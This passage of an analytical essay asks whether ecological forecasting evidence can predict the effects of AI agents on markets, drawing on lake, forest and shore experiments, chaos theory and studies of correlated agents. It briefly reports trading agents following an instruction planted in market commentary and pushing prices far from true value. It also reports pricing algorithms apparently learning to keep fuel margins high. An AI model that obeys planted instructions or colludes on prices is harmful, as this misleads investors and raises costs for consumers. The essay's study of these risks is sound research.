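This is worse than the situation Yodzis described, because here even the signs of the links were unknown. It also undermines the common check of changing the best-fitting model slightly to see whether its forecast stays the same, because a model that fits equally well may have very different parameter values. In one microcosm, two models with very similar values gave different forecasts after three days, and two with very different values gave similar ones.

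Nobody applied these presses to the living cultures, so the 91% measures disagreement between models rather than how often they were wrong. Botelho and colleagues tested accuracy separately, by fitting models to the first 18 days and forecasting the 19th. In every microcosm, all of the 50 best models missed the true level of at least one species by more than 25%. This test is harsh, because one bad count is enough to fail it. But the models also did no better than assuming that nothing would change between day 18 and day 19.

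### Comparing action with inaction

Simulations have given a more hopeful result. In *Informing management decisions for ecological networks* (2020), Adams, Sisson and colleagues generated 1,000 ecosystems of two to nine species and simulated 20 years of imperfect monitoring in each. They fitted models to the monitoring data, wiped out one predator at the end of year 20, and used the models to predict whether each remaining species would be more or less abundant ten years later than if the predator had been left alone.

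The fitted models gave the right direction more than 70% of the time in every type of network. This held even under the poorest monitoring the researchers considered realistic, with one count every four years and typical errors of 40%. Some of these predictions were presumably easy, such as that prey increase when their only predator disappears.

The difference between acting and not acting can be easier to predict than the outcome of either, because some errors affect both forecasts equally. Suppose that small sellers' income next year will be between 80 and 120, depending on the wider economy, and that AI agents will take 5% of it. With agents, income will be between 76 and 114. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so neither forecast on its own shows whether agents do harm, but whatever the wider economy does, sellers lose between 4 and 6 to agents.

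The size of the eradication's effect was about as uncertain as the forecasts themselves, although Adams and colleagues had expected this kind of cancelling to make it easier to forecast. They suggest that this was because many of the ecosystems were already settling down, so they were fairly easy to forecast without the eradication. Most of the uncertainty came from the eradication itself, which changed how species' populations were developing. The forecasts with and without it therefore shared little error that could cancel, and only the direction of the effect was easier to predict.

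The 70% accuracy is also a best case. The researchers fitted the same equations that had generated the data, so their models could be wrong only about the numbers in those equations, not about how the ecosystem works. They also knew which species ate which and had to estimate only how strong those links were. When they instead assumed feeding links between all species on different levels of the food chain, accuracy dropped but stayed above 65%.

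The simulated ecosystems had no random shocks either. In a real lake, a hard winter may kill half the fish and change the plankton for years. An analyst whose model leaves out winters will attribute those changes to links between species. Recessions and changes of fashion can mislead an analyst of markets in the same way.

The findings from the microcosms and the simulations conflict less than they seem to, because a forecast can be ambiguous by the 85% standard and still be better than a guess. Suppose that the unambiguous 9% of forecasts are all correct, that the models split two to one on average in the other 91%, and that these splits match the true odds. A forecaster who always sides with the majority would then be right in

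$$0.09 + 0.91 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.70$$

of cases, about the level that Adams and colleagues reported. Whether the splits do match the true odds is unknown, since that would take real presses. A 70% chance may be good enough for an official choosing between two cheap policies. It would be a poor basis for wiping out a species, which nobody can undo.

### Fences and food in the Yukon

Researchers at Kluane, in the boreal forest of north-west Canada, made sustained experimental changes to the ecosystem for about a decade. They fenced lynx and coyotes out of a square kilometre of forest, put out commercial rabbit food for the snowshoe hares, did both on another site, spread fertiliser from the air, and fenced hares out of smaller plots. In *Testing Hypotheses of Community Organization for the Kluane Ecosystem*, Sinclair, Krebs and colleagues compared seven such experiments with 27 simple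 models. Each model specified which levels of the food chain control which, from soil nutrients through plants and herbivores to predators, and so implied whether each level should rise, fall or stay the same.

The direct effects fitted one of the 27 models, in which neighbouring levels of the food chain affect each other in both directions. Indirect effects were weak or too small to detect. For example, fencing out predators increased the number of herbivores, but the researchers found no resulting loss of willow or birch.

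Several models got the direction of one indirect effect wrong. They implied that soil nitrogen would fall where hares were kept out, because more plants would survive to use it, but nitrate was higher inside the hare fence, at 8.3 parts per million against 5.2 outside. Sinclair and colleagues think this is because shrubs that hares have browsed grow back vigorously and draw more nitrogen from the soil. The models tracked the amount of vegetation but did not account for a change in how fast it grew. Judged strictly, none of the 27 models matched every result.

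Kluane also offers a check on the formula for net effects, $-A^{-1}p$, in which the response to two presses is the sum of the responses to each. Krebs, Boutin and colleagues (1995), in *Impact of Food and Predation on the Snowshoe Hare Cycle*, report hare densities for the peak and decline of the hares' cycle of boom and bust:

| Treatment | Hare density relative to untreated forest |
|---|---|
| Predators fenced out | 2 times |
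| Food added | 3 times |
| Both, if the effects added | 4 times |
| Both, if the effects multiplied | 6 times |
| Both, as measured | 11 times |

Only one site had both treatments, so the 11 is a rough figure, but it is far from 4. The likely reason is that extra food supported more hares, which drew in more predators. In the winter when hares peaked, Sinclair and colleagues counted seven times as many coyote tracks around a site with added food as around untreated forest. When the hares declined, the total weight of herbivores fell by about two-thirds in a year on the unfenced site with food, but by about 6% on the fenced site with food. Someone who had studied shopping agents in one market and pricing agents in another could be just as wrong about a market with both.

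The causes of death among the hares would have been a poor guide to these results. According to UBC News' *Arctic stakeout yields hare-raising results*, predators caused 83% of deaths among hares wearing radio collars between 1989 and 1993, and starvation only 9%. Extra food nevertheless raised hare numbers more than the fence did, though an analyst with those records might have expected it to matter little. The comparison isn't quite fair, because owls and hawks could still hunt inside the fence. But the records list what killed each hare, not how many hares there would be if the food supply changed, and sales records have the same weakness.

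The team was also surprised by links it had not measured. Fertiliser made the plants grow much faster, but red squirrels and ground squirrels became scarcer. Krebs, Boonstra and colleagues, in *Conclusions and Future Directions*, suspect that the fertiliser reduced the mushrooms that red squirrels eat. Nobody had counted the mushrooms for most of the project. The researchers had expected predators to switch to red squirrels when hare numbers crashed, but most predators left or starved first.

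Even so, Kluane provides some of the best evidence for the strong-links position. Dozens of species live in the forest, but Sinclair and colleagues found that a few strong links dominate it, and nearly all of these involve the snowshoe hare. A forecaster who knew only about hares, their predators and their winter food would have predicted most of the large changes, but not the results for nitrogen or squirrels.

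### A lake and the seashore

Stephen Carpenter and James Kitchell used lake experiments to test a forecast about whole levels of the food chain. They predicted that more plankton-eating fish would mean fewer zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae, and therefore more algae. From 1984 to 1990, they added and removed fish in Tuesday Lake in Michigan. *Community Interaction Webs and Zooplankton Responses to Planktivory Manipulations* (Ives, Carpenter and Dennis, 1999) reports that the forecast was broadly right and that algae increased with the number of plankton-eating fish.

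The forecast failed for many of the groups within the zooplankton. Of the nine groups that Ives and colleagues followed, three became scarcer in years when fish ate more zooplankton, one hardly changed and five became more common. Much of this happened because fish readily ate one large water flea, *Daphnia pulex*, which allowed its smaller competitors to flourish. This is the best field evidence here that totals are easier to forecast than their parts, and it also shows that one strong interaction can affect several species.

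Ives and colleagues then estimated the links between groups from week-to-week changes and used them to calculate the long-run effects of more fish. The results closely matched the observed changes. But both the links and the observed changes came from the same seven years of data, so the match shows that the links can explain the changes but doesn't show that they could have predicted them. Their study had two advantages over the microcosm study. The fish population changed greatly while they were collecting data, and they used what biologists already knew to fix the signs of many links in advance.

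Rocky shores are easier to experiment on than lakes because researchers can remove starfish or limpets by hand. *Indirect Effects in Marine Rocky Intertidal Interaction Webs* (Menge, 1995) reviewed experiments in 23 rocky-shore habitats and estimated that indirect effects made up about 40% of the resulting change, with a range of 24% to 61% (Iles and Novak quote a slightly wider range). Keystone predation, the pattern in the invented market, was the most common indirect effect, at 35% of the total.

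Menge concludes that indirect effects may be more predictable than theory suggests. But he included only species with strong interactions and explained changes that had already happened, so his conclusion warrants some caution.

Whether a total rises or falls can depend on what it includes. In the 1960s, Robert Paine removed starfish from a shore in Washington State, and mussels crowded out seven other species that live attached to the rock. Ecologists have long cited this as evidence that predators increase diversity. But mussel beds shelter more than 300 smaller species, so a count that includes them rises when the starfish disappear. Similarly, someone forecasting the number of businesses after AI agents arrive would have to decide whether to count firms that operate inside a large marketplace.

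### Otters and cats

Sea otters eat sea urchins, and urchins eat kelp, so otters should help kelp. James Estes and David Duggins tested this in 1995 in *Sea Otters and Kelp Forests in Alaska*, using surveys of more than 150 sites. Urchins were scarce and kelp was plentiful where otters lived, and the reverse was true where they were absent. At sites that otters were recolonising, urchins declined and kelp increased.

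The size of the change was much less consistent than its direction. Urchins declined by about half in the Aleutian Islands after otters spread there, but almost disappeared in south-east Alaska, where the kelp also recovered faster. A forecaster could have used the results from one region to predict the direction of the change in the other, but not its size.

The direction of sea otters' effect on kelp is reliable, probably because the path has only two links (otters eat urchins, and urchins eat kelp), both are strong, and no similarly strong path opposes it. In parts of California, where lobsters and large fish also eat urchins, ecologists have disputed how much the kelp depends on otters.

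On Macquarie Island, between Australia and Antarctica, rangers removed the last cats in 2000 because cats were killing seabirds. Rabbits then multiplied and stripped much of the vegetation from the slopes. In *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island* (2009), Dana Bergstrom and colleagues blamed the loss of the cats, which had eaten rabbits. John Dowding and colleagues replied the same year that this overstated the cats' role. Managers had been using the myxoma virus to control rabbits since the 1970s, and Dowding's team thought that changes in its effect could explain much of the increase in rabbits.

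It was hard to tell how much cats eating rabbits had kept numbers down while the virus was also killing rabbits, and no part of the island was left with cats for comparison. If the virus weakened at about the time the cats disappeared, the rabbit counts alone can't separate the two causes. Economists would have the same problem if an economy took up AI agents during a recession. Managers eventually removed the rabbits, rats and mice in a single campaign, and declared the island free of all of them in 2014.

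### How much detail a model should include

If strong links decide most outcomes, it might be better to leave the weak ones out of a model. Tam, Lucey and colleagues (2025), in *Is there a "sweet spot" of model complexity for qualitative models*, tested this with a detailed model of the sea off Nova Scotia, which had 27 groups of organisms, one fishery and numerical link strengths. They made six simpler versions that recorded only whether each link was positive or negative. One version kept every link, and the others left out links below a threshold, which ranged from 10% to 50% of a predator's diet or a prey's deaths. They then raised or lowered algae, small fish, seals and fishing, and compared the directions of change with those in the detailed model.

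The best level of detail depended on the press, although they had hoped to find a single one. For algae, the versions that left out links below 10% to 30% came closest to the detailed model. For small fish and fishing, the versions with only the strongest links came closest. Some of the agreement for small fish is less impressive because most groups hardly changed in either model.

The version that included every link did poorly in most scenarios. That makes sense, because a model that specifies only the sign of each link draws its strength at random, and a link that is weak in reality can end up as strong as an important one. So Iles and Novak's warning against dropping weak links probably doesn't apply to models of this kind.

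However, the test compared the versions with another model, so it can't show which version would have predicted the real sea. Tam and colleagues recommend running several versions and trusting the effects that appear in most of them. Given the results of the microcosm study, agreement between models is less reassuring than it might seem, particularly when all the models come from the same original.

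### What the record favours

The field evidence favours the strong-links position on the direction of an effect, as long as the path is short. The otter, water flea and hare cases all fit it. For pairs of species without such a path, the evidence favours the pessimists. Even in simulations with a known network and no shocks, the predicted direction was wrong in up to three cases out of ten, and the direction usually could not be determined from the microcosm records.

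There is less evidence that totals are easier to forecast than their parts, but it looks encouraging. The algae in Tuesday Lake behaved as forecast, while the zooplankton groups responded differently from one another. At Kluane, Krebs and colleagues concluded that losing any one predator species would make little difference, because the others would eat the hares it left. Total predation should then be easier to forecast than any one predator's share, though the team did not test this by removing predators one species at a time.

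Nobody in this record was good at forecasting the size of effects. Otters halved the urchins in one region and nearly eliminated them in another. At Kluane, two treatments together had almost three times the sum of their separate effects, and ten years was too short to see the plants' full response.

The successes may also make forecasting look easier than it is. Menge found that researchers on rocky shores had tended to start by manipulating the species responsible for most of the indirect effects. It is encouraging that experienced ecologists can pick out such species, but it also means that their experiments provide more evidence about strong links than about the rest of the web. AI agents may enter markets where nobody yet knows which links are strong.

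## How far ahead a forecast can reach

A correct forecast of the plants' full response at Kluane could still have seemed wrong when the project ended. A forecast therefore needs a date as well as a direction of change, and ecologists have a way to work out how far ahead they can forecast.

*The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* (Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues, 2015) defines the forecast horizon as the time at which forecasts stop being good enough to use. The forecaster chooses a measure of accuracy, such as the correlation between predicted and actual numbers, and the lowest accuracy that is still useful. The horizon is the point where average accuracy drops below that threshold.

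One of their worked cases is the Ricker model of a single population,

$$N_{t+1} = N_t\, e^{r(1-N_t/K)},$$

where $N_t$ is the number of animals in generation $t$, $r$ is the growth rate and $K$ is the carrying capacity. If $r$ is large enough, the numbers swing up and down without ever settling into a pattern. Petchey and colleagues ran the model once to represent the real population and again as a forecast, with small errors in the starting number or the growth rate. The correlation between the two runs started close to 1 and fell almost to zero within 30 generations at most. When the growth rate was poorly known, a better count of the starting population hardly helped. Chance births and deaths in the "real" population brought the horizon very close, however good the other information was.

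Their threshold, a correlation of 0.5, was arbitrary, and in practice they would let the people who use the forecasts choose it. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, give the example of farmers who need weather forecasts that are right 80% of the time. If forecasts stay that accurate for only ten days, paying for better monthly forecasts doesn't help them. A regulator who only wants to know whether small sellers will lose income can accept a lower threshold than a bank that lends to those sellers, so forecasts of the same market can be useful further ahead for the regulator than for the bank.

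Three things can limit how far ahead a forecast reaches after a lasting change such as the arrival of AI agents. The economy's early response may be in the opposite direction from the long-term effect, small errors may grow, and the economy may change again before it has settled.

### Early responses can point the wrong way

In the invented market, suppose that agent trade jumps to a level $p$ and stays there. Large sellers' income then falls gradually towards $-0.6p$, and small sellers' income follows

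$$x_2(t) = p\,\big[\,0.12\,(1-e^{-t}) - 0.42\,t\,e^{-t}\,\big].$$

One unit of time here is one adjustment time, in which a group facing a single lasting change moves 63% of the way to its new level. The direct loss starts at once. The indirect gain has to wait until large sellers have lost income, so it arrives later:

| Time since the jump | Share of the direct loss that has arrived | Share of the indirect gain that has arrived | Small sellers' income, $p=1$ |
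|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 9% | −0.080 |
| 1 | 63% | 26% | −0.079 |
| 2 | 86% | 59% | −0.010 |
| 3 | 95% | 80% | +0.051 |
| 5 | 99% | 96% | +0.105 |

Small sellers are worse off until about $t = 2.1$ and end up 0.12 better off. If the adjustment time is six months, they are behind for almost 13 months. A one-year trial would therefore suggest that agents harm small sellers, and a government that blocked the change to protect them would deny them the later gain.

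Each extra step in a path delays an effect by about one adjustment time. Half of a direct effect arrives by $t = 0.7$, half of a two-step effect by 1.7, and half of a three-step effect by 2.7. Early data therefore show mostly direct effects, even where the indirect ones will eventually be larger.

The date of the reversal is also hard to forecast. If large sellers take income from small ones with a strength of 0.6 instead of 0.7, small sellers still gain in the end, but the turning point moves from 2.1 to 2.9, so a 14% error in this one link delays the reversal by more than a third.

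So forecasts don't always get worse the further ahead they reach. In this market, a gain forecast from the net-effects matrix would be wrong for the first two adjustment times and right afterwards. Petchey and colleagues use the term "forecast blind-spot" for a period in which useful forecasts are impossible. They mention a study of extinction risk in which forecasts were fairly certain for the near and the distant future but uncertain in between.

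As a rule of thumb for ecological experiments, Yodzis suggested sustaining a disturbance for at least twice the generation time of the longest-lived prey to see its long-term effects. Attayde and Hansson's lake experiment would have had to run for some months to meet this rule, but even its counts at 14 and 28 days show how much the date matters. The direction of the fish's effect was unclear for 90% of the zooplankton measures after 14 days, but for only 40% after 28 days.

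The share for phytoplankton stayed at 81%, but the list of clear effects changed. On day 14, the alga *Pandorina* seemed almost certain to benefit from fish, but by day 28 the probability had dropped to 37%. For another genus, *Snowella*, the probability rose from 75% to near certainty. Attayde and Hansson suggest that effects may be least predictable while a community is still adjusting and become clearer as it settles. Two dates are weak evidence for this, but the invented market behaves the same way.

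### Petrol stations that took a year to respond

Software that sets petrol prices has produced a similar delay in a real market. The software, which learns from past sales, costs and rivals' prices, became widely available in Germany around 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) studied its effect using price records for every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018.

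No public list shows which stations use such software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour. They measured how often a station changed its prices, how large the changes were and how fast it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures broke from their earlier pattern within four weeks of each other. Most of the breaks came in mid-2017. Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect profit, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to isolate the part of the decision that came from head office.

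In areas with two stations, margins (the gap between the retail and the wholesale price) rose by 38% if both adopted the software and did not change if only one did. The rise began only about a year after both had adopted, so a study that ended in early 2018 would probably have found no effect on margins. The records end about 18 months after most stations adopted, so they cover roughly six months of higher margins and can't show where margins settled.

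Assad and colleagues think that the algorithms needed the year to learn. Where both stations had adopted them, each became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, so undercutting stopped being profitable. This is plausible, and the change in behaviour came at about the same time as the rise in margins. But the adoption dates are estimates, so the length of the delay is uncertain.

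Simulations would not have predicted a delay of a year. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), earlier simulated algorithms took about a million pricing periods to settle on high prices, and a newer approach cuts this to about 50,000. German stations change prices about once an hour, so a million periods would take 114 years and 50,000 would take almost six. Clark and Ershov (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that real software may learn faster partly because it starts with historical data.

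The reported direction of the effect has been more consistent than its size. The 2021 draft put the average rise in margins among all adopters at about 9%, while Clark and Ershov's summary of a later version puts it at 15%. For small markets where every station adopted, their figure is almost 40%, but MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gave a figure of 30% when announcing a talk by Ershov, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* describes the rise as almost a third. The published article, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), keeps the main finding that margins in markets with two or three stations rise only if all of them adopt.

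A later Swedish study, Friberg's *Pricing Algorithms* (2025), found something different. Friberg had detailed information on which stations used which software between 2021 and 2023, so he didn't need to infer it. Only a handful used AI, and their margins were somewhat lower on average, though they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. This doesn't necessarily contradict the German result, because an AI station in Sweden would rarely have had a rival that also used AI. Still, the German rise, or its delay, may not recur elsewhere.

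In another case from the German market, the early effect was larger than the later one. In March 2026, after war in Iran had pushed up oil prices, the government proposed limiting how often stations could raise their prices. Siemroth (2026) forecast that this would lower prices in the morning, raise them in the evening and benefit the firms. The rule took effect on 1 April. *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) compares margins shortly before and after that date and finds that they rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre for petrol, with no significant change for diesel. Siemroth was therefore right about the direction for petrol, but the rise was largest immediately after the change and then shrank. An analyst who extrapolated from the first few days would have overestimated the later rise, whereas the same method would have predicted no rise from the pricing software.

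### Small errors can grow

A forecaster never knows the present state of a system exactly. Suppose that her starting figures are wrong by a small amount $\delta_0$. After a time $t$, the error in her forecast is roughly

$$\delta_t = \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}.$$

The number $\lambda$ is called the Lyapunov exponent. If it is negative, the error dies away. In the invented market $\lambda$ is $-1$, so a mistake of 0.1 about small sellers' present income shrinks to less than 0.04 after one adjustment time. If $\lambda$ is positive, the error grows. A system is chaotic if errors grow in this way while its levels stay within bounds. Its present state determines its future, but only someone who knew the present state perfectly could work that future out.

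If $\Delta$ is the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate, setting $\delta_t = \Delta$ gives the horizon:

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy of the starting figures. Each tenfold improvement in accuracy therefore adds the same amount of time to the horizon, however much harder it is to achieve than the one before.

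The best-known measurement of $\lambda$ in a complex food web comes from a 90-litre tank of Baltic seawater in a German laboratory. Benincà, Huisman and colleagues (2008), in *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community*, analysed 2,319 days of twice-weekly counts of bacteria, algae and the small animals that eat them. Temperature and light followed the same routine throughout, but the abundances varied over several orders of magnitude and never settled.

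Benincà and colleagues trained a neural network to predict each group from its own numbers and those of the groups it was linked to. The network explained 70% to 90% of the variation for most groups a few days ahead, but its predictions 15 to 30 days ahead were much worse. Random disturbances could also cause this decay, so the researchers compared the network with the best linear model, and the network did significantly better. They also estimated $\lambda$ directly from how fast similar states of the tank drifted apart, and got about 0.057 per day, with close agreement between groups. A second method, which is less sensitive to noise, gave 0.04 per day.

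An error that grows at 0.057 per day doubles every 12 days. Counting the plankton ten times as accurately would extend the forecast horizon by about 40 days, and a hundred times as accurately by about 80. Petchey and colleagues reanalysed the forecasts and found that groups with more feeding links tended to have slightly shorter horizons, though this could have been due to chance.

*Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems* (2022) applied several tests to 172 records of wild populations and found evidence of chaos in more than 30%. Traditional models that treat each species in isolation found it in fewer than 10%. Chaos was most common in plankton and insects and least common in birds and mammals, and forecast errors grew more slowly in species with longer generations. In Benincà and colleagues' tank, forecasts reached 5 to 15 generations ahead.

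Chaos can arise even in small networks. *Asymmetric interactions and feast–famine cycles drive chaos in microbial populations* reports it in cultures of just two types of *E. coli* that went through repeated cycles of plenty and starvation. *Differences in initial abundances reveal divergent dynamic structures in Gause's predator–prey experiments* reanalysed a classic set of experiments with one predator species and one prey species, and found that many repeat trials diverged quickly even when they began with similar numbers of each.

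Some properties of a whole community can be forecast further ahead than the abundance of a single species. In *Chaotic turnover of rare and abundant species*, Mallmin, Traulsen and De Monte (2024) simulated communities with strong interactions between species and a little immigration. Each species alternated unpredictably between long periods of rarity and short periods of abundance, but the overall distribution of abundances stayed the same. In another simulation, Petchey and colleagues found that when competing species evolved, forecasts of their total mass stayed useful for longer than forecasts of one species. Similarly, the number of large shops in a market might hardly change over five years, even if nobody can predict which shops will be large.

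"Net effect" would also need a different meaning in a chaotic market, because the formula $-A^{-1}p$ gives the shift from one steady state to another, and a chaotic system never settles into one. A forecaster could still ask whether agents raise or lower small sellers' average income over many years, much as a climate scientist can forecast warmer summers without knowing the weather on any given day. That average may respond predictably, but the formula no longer guarantees that it will.

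It is an open question whether markets full of agents would be chaotic. If they were, and if forecasts of them also failed after 5 to 15 rounds of adjustment, a forecast for software that changes prices every hour would fail within a day. This is conjecture, though it would fit the speed of some market crises.

### The economy may change before it settles

AI companies now replace their leading models every few months, while many employers review wages once a year and a shop's lease can run for several years. If a new model arrives every six months and the groups in the invented market take a year to adjust, only 39% of each model's direct effect on small sellers, and 9% of its indirect effect through large sellers, has arrived when the next model replaces it. Because the market never has time to settle, no model's net effect appears.

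When Regmi and colleagues swapped the model in their simulated town, every outcome they measured changed. This suggests that frequent replacement could matter, because a new model that behaves differently from the last would change the press. Real shopping agents might differ less from one model to the next, because their users' budgets and instructions stay the same.

If models differ but don't drift in any direction, the long-run effect may still be predictable. Suppose that successive models alternate between directly costing small sellers 0.3 and 0.5, with nothing else changing. The first model alone would eventually raise their income by $0.12$, and the second alone would lower it by $0.08$. If the models alternate rapidly, the change in income stays near $+0.02$, the result for the average cost of 0.4. A forecaster therefore needs to know the average cost across models that nobody has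 built yet, though not which model will be in use on a given date.

If agent trade rises by the same amount in every unit of time, small sellers stay below their old income until about $t = 4.2$, twice as long as after a single jump. This happens because new agents keep arriving, and their harm takes effect faster than their benefits. If the adjustment time is a year, the forecast of a gain would look wrong for more than four years. During that time, some sellers would close, and agents might change the links between those that remained.

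Rules change too. Germany's limit on price rises came about nine years after the pricing software became widely available. The 2021 estimate of the software's effect covers stations that could raise prices at any hour, so researchers would have to measure the effect again under the new rule.

An analyst can't infer how quickly a market will settle from how fast its computers run. Faster software could let markets settle before anything else changes, but some firms may have a reason to prevent this. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) models firms that choose how fast their pricing algorithms learn. In markets where one firm's price cut encourages its rival to cut as well, a fast algorithm gains customers but speeds up the rival's cuts, so both firms sooner lose the profits they earn while prices are falling. A firm can therefore earn more by choosing a slow algorithm. The paper concludes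 that competition authorities can't rely on steady states alone and may need to examine how firms choose the speed of adjustment. In contests where one side's gain is the other's loss, the incentive is reversed and both sides race to be faster.

The long-run net effect of any particular model is usually hypothetical, because it describes where the economy would go if that model stayed in use and nothing else changed. It can still be worth calculating, because it shows the direction in which the model is moving the economy, and if many successive models move it the same way, their effects will add up. For example, agents that compare prices at all may weaken famous brands, whichever company makes the agents. Forecasts of the distant future are more reliable when they are based on features that many models share than on the behaviour of this year's model.

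### Short, middle and long range

The ranges in this table are multiples of the adjustment time, because a month is short for a lease and very long for software that changes prices every hour.

| Range | What a forecaster can often predict | What remains hard to predict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short: less than one adjustment time | The direction of strong direct effects; levels a few generations ahead, even in a chaotic food web | Indirect effects, most of which have yet to arrive | Benincà and colleagues for plankton levels; **inference** from the invented market for economies |
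| Middle: one to five adjustment times | That early results may fade, grow or reverse | The date of a reversal, and the direction of effects close to it | Assad and colleagues and *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* for delay and fading; **inference** for reversals in economies |
| Long: more than five adjustment times, with agents and rules much the same | The direction of net effects along short, strong paths; the overall spread of sizes | The level of any one group on a given date, if the system is chaotic | Field experiments for direction in ecosystems; Mallmin and colleagues' simulations for the spread; **inference** for economies |
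| Long, with agents or rules changing along the way | The direction of a push that successive models share | The final net effect of any one model | **Inference** |

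## Whether similar agents make an economy easier to forecast

If most AI agents run on a few models, a forecaster may need to understand only those models. Among 10,000 shopping agents, there are almost 100 million possible links. If they all run on four models, and agents on the same model behave alike, the forecaster can treat them as four groups with 12 possible links between them. She can also test each model before its agents enter the market, which nobody can do with 10,000 human shoppers.

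However, as Hadfield and Koh point out, agents' mistakes cancel out only if the mistakes are independent. Agents that share a model, data or rules may all make the same choice at the same time. This is called correlated behaviour.

### Why shared errors don't average out

Suppose that each of $N$ agents makes an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two agents have a correlation of $r$. The variance of their average error is

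$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right).$$

If the errors are independent, $r$ is zero and the variance shrinks towards zero as more agents join. If $r$ is positive, the variance shrinks only towards $r\sigma^2$. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a large difference:

| Number of agents | Variance of the average, $r=0$ | Variance of the average, $r=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.1\,\sigma^2$ | $0.19\,\sigma^2$ |
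| 100 | $0.01\,\sigma^2$ | $0.109\,\sigma^2$ |
| 10,000 | $0.0001\,\sigma^2$ | $0.10009\,\sigma^2$ |

If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.1, going from 100 agents to 10,000 reduces the variance of their average error by only 8%. The 10,000 agents average out their errors about as well as ten independent agents would. More generally, a very large population with correlation $r$ is equivalent to $1/r$ independent agents.

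For AI models, $r$ may be much higher than 0.1. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and compared what was left. Averaging more models could not reduce the variance below about half that of a single model, so the whole population is equivalent to about two independent traders.

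More capable models were also more alike, while whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If that holds generally, a forecaster can't find the groups by counting companies. But seven models give only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be. Agents may also become more alike once they are in use, for example if cheating spreads from one to another, so tests of separate models could underestimate $r$.

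Correlated behaviour can also make a market more predictable. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for an asset whose true value they knew and changed twice. As agents running on a single model replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. They then gave every agent commentary claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. With only AI agents trading, the price was five to seven times further from the true value than with only random traders.

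The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower value, so some of the damage came from agents following it. Still, the two results together show that a forecaster would need to know whether the agents' shared information is accurate. If she knows it is, she can predict that the price will stay near the true value, but if she can't tell, adding more agents makes her price forecast less certain.

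### Identical agents that behaved differently

Agents running on the same model don't always act alike. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), an article published by the European Central Bank in May, describes simulations of investors deciding whether to take their money out of a fund. The fund fails if its investments do badly enough and survives if they do well enough, whatever the investors do. In between, it survives only if most investors stay, so each investor's best choice depends on what the others do.

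Some of the simulated investors used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of how much each action pays. These investors all withdrew their money, even when the fund was strong enough to survive. Those who stayed in the fund sometimes lost everything, while those who left always got a small payment. Each loss lowered the estimated value of staying, and once investors always left, they couldn't learn that staying would now pay. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

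The other investors were language models, which reasoned from a written description of the situation. None withdrew when the fund was strong. In the middle range, some withdrew and others stayed, although they were identical and had the same instructions. Economic theory allows two outcomes in this range, and nothing in the instructions favoured either, so the models formed different beliefs about what the others would do. When Anand and colleagues gave each model a slightly different private estimate of the fund's strength, their beliefs became more alike and they made the same choice. The estimates had no effect on the Q-learning investors.

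The Q-learning investors were therefore easier to forecast than the language models, but their behaviour was worse for everyone. Although the language models were less predictable individually, their total withdrawals might still be predictable if their differences are independent. If each of 10,000 agents independently has a 40% chance of leaving, the share that leaves will almost always be between 39% and 41%. But if one news story changes all their beliefs at once, the share could be close to 0% or 100%. The value of $r$ determines which of these cases a real fund would face, and information can change $r$ even when the agents stay the same.

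### Drawing the groups

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found large differences between model families in how they trade, which provides some support for grouping agents by model. It also found large differences between roles in the market, so a forecaster might need a row for each combination of model and role. Four models in three roles would then need 12 rows instead of four.

Agents' goals also affect the pattern of their losses. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained agents on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. They rewarded one type for steady returns, a second for frequent trading (a rough stand-in for market manipulation), and a third for following recent price trends. The trend followers had the most frequent periods of heavy losses, though these were short, while the frequent traders had the fewest and longest.

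Even agents with the same goal could behave differently. On two of the three currencies, agents rewarded for steady returns stopped trading under one of the two learning methods. Aldridge and colleagues trained each type separately, and its trades did not move prices, so the study can't show how the types would affect a market. They also trained each combination only once and judged the results by looking at charts. The study is therefore better evidence that an agent's goal affects its behaviour than that manipulators in general have rare but long losses.

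A forecaster who correctly groups similar agents can still misjudge which groups will act. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated markets with 15 agents, five on each of three models. They announced the same layoffs in two ways, once with only the facts and once with an explanation added. Agents on the Mistral model, a third of the total in both cases, placed 17.5% of the orders after the factual version and 57.4% after the version with an explanation. Across all agents, sell orders exceeded buy orders by 54 after the factual version, while buy orders exceeded sell orders by 55 when the explanation was added.

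In a second event, where a company issued shares to raise money, different wording again changed which models traded, but total orders hardly changed because the models' responses offset one another. Li and Bandyopadhyay then tested six new events, adding one favourable and one unfavourable opinion to the same facts. On average, this shifted about a fifth of the trading decisions from some models to others. When they repeated the test with new wording, decisions shifted towards the same models in only three of the six events.

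All three models are small, and larger ones may be less sensitive to wording. If they aren't, the strengths in a forecaster's interaction matrix depend on how journalists phrase the news. A forecaster who tested each model on one version of an announcement could predict the wrong direction of trading because newspapers printed a different version.

### When it matters that agents share a model

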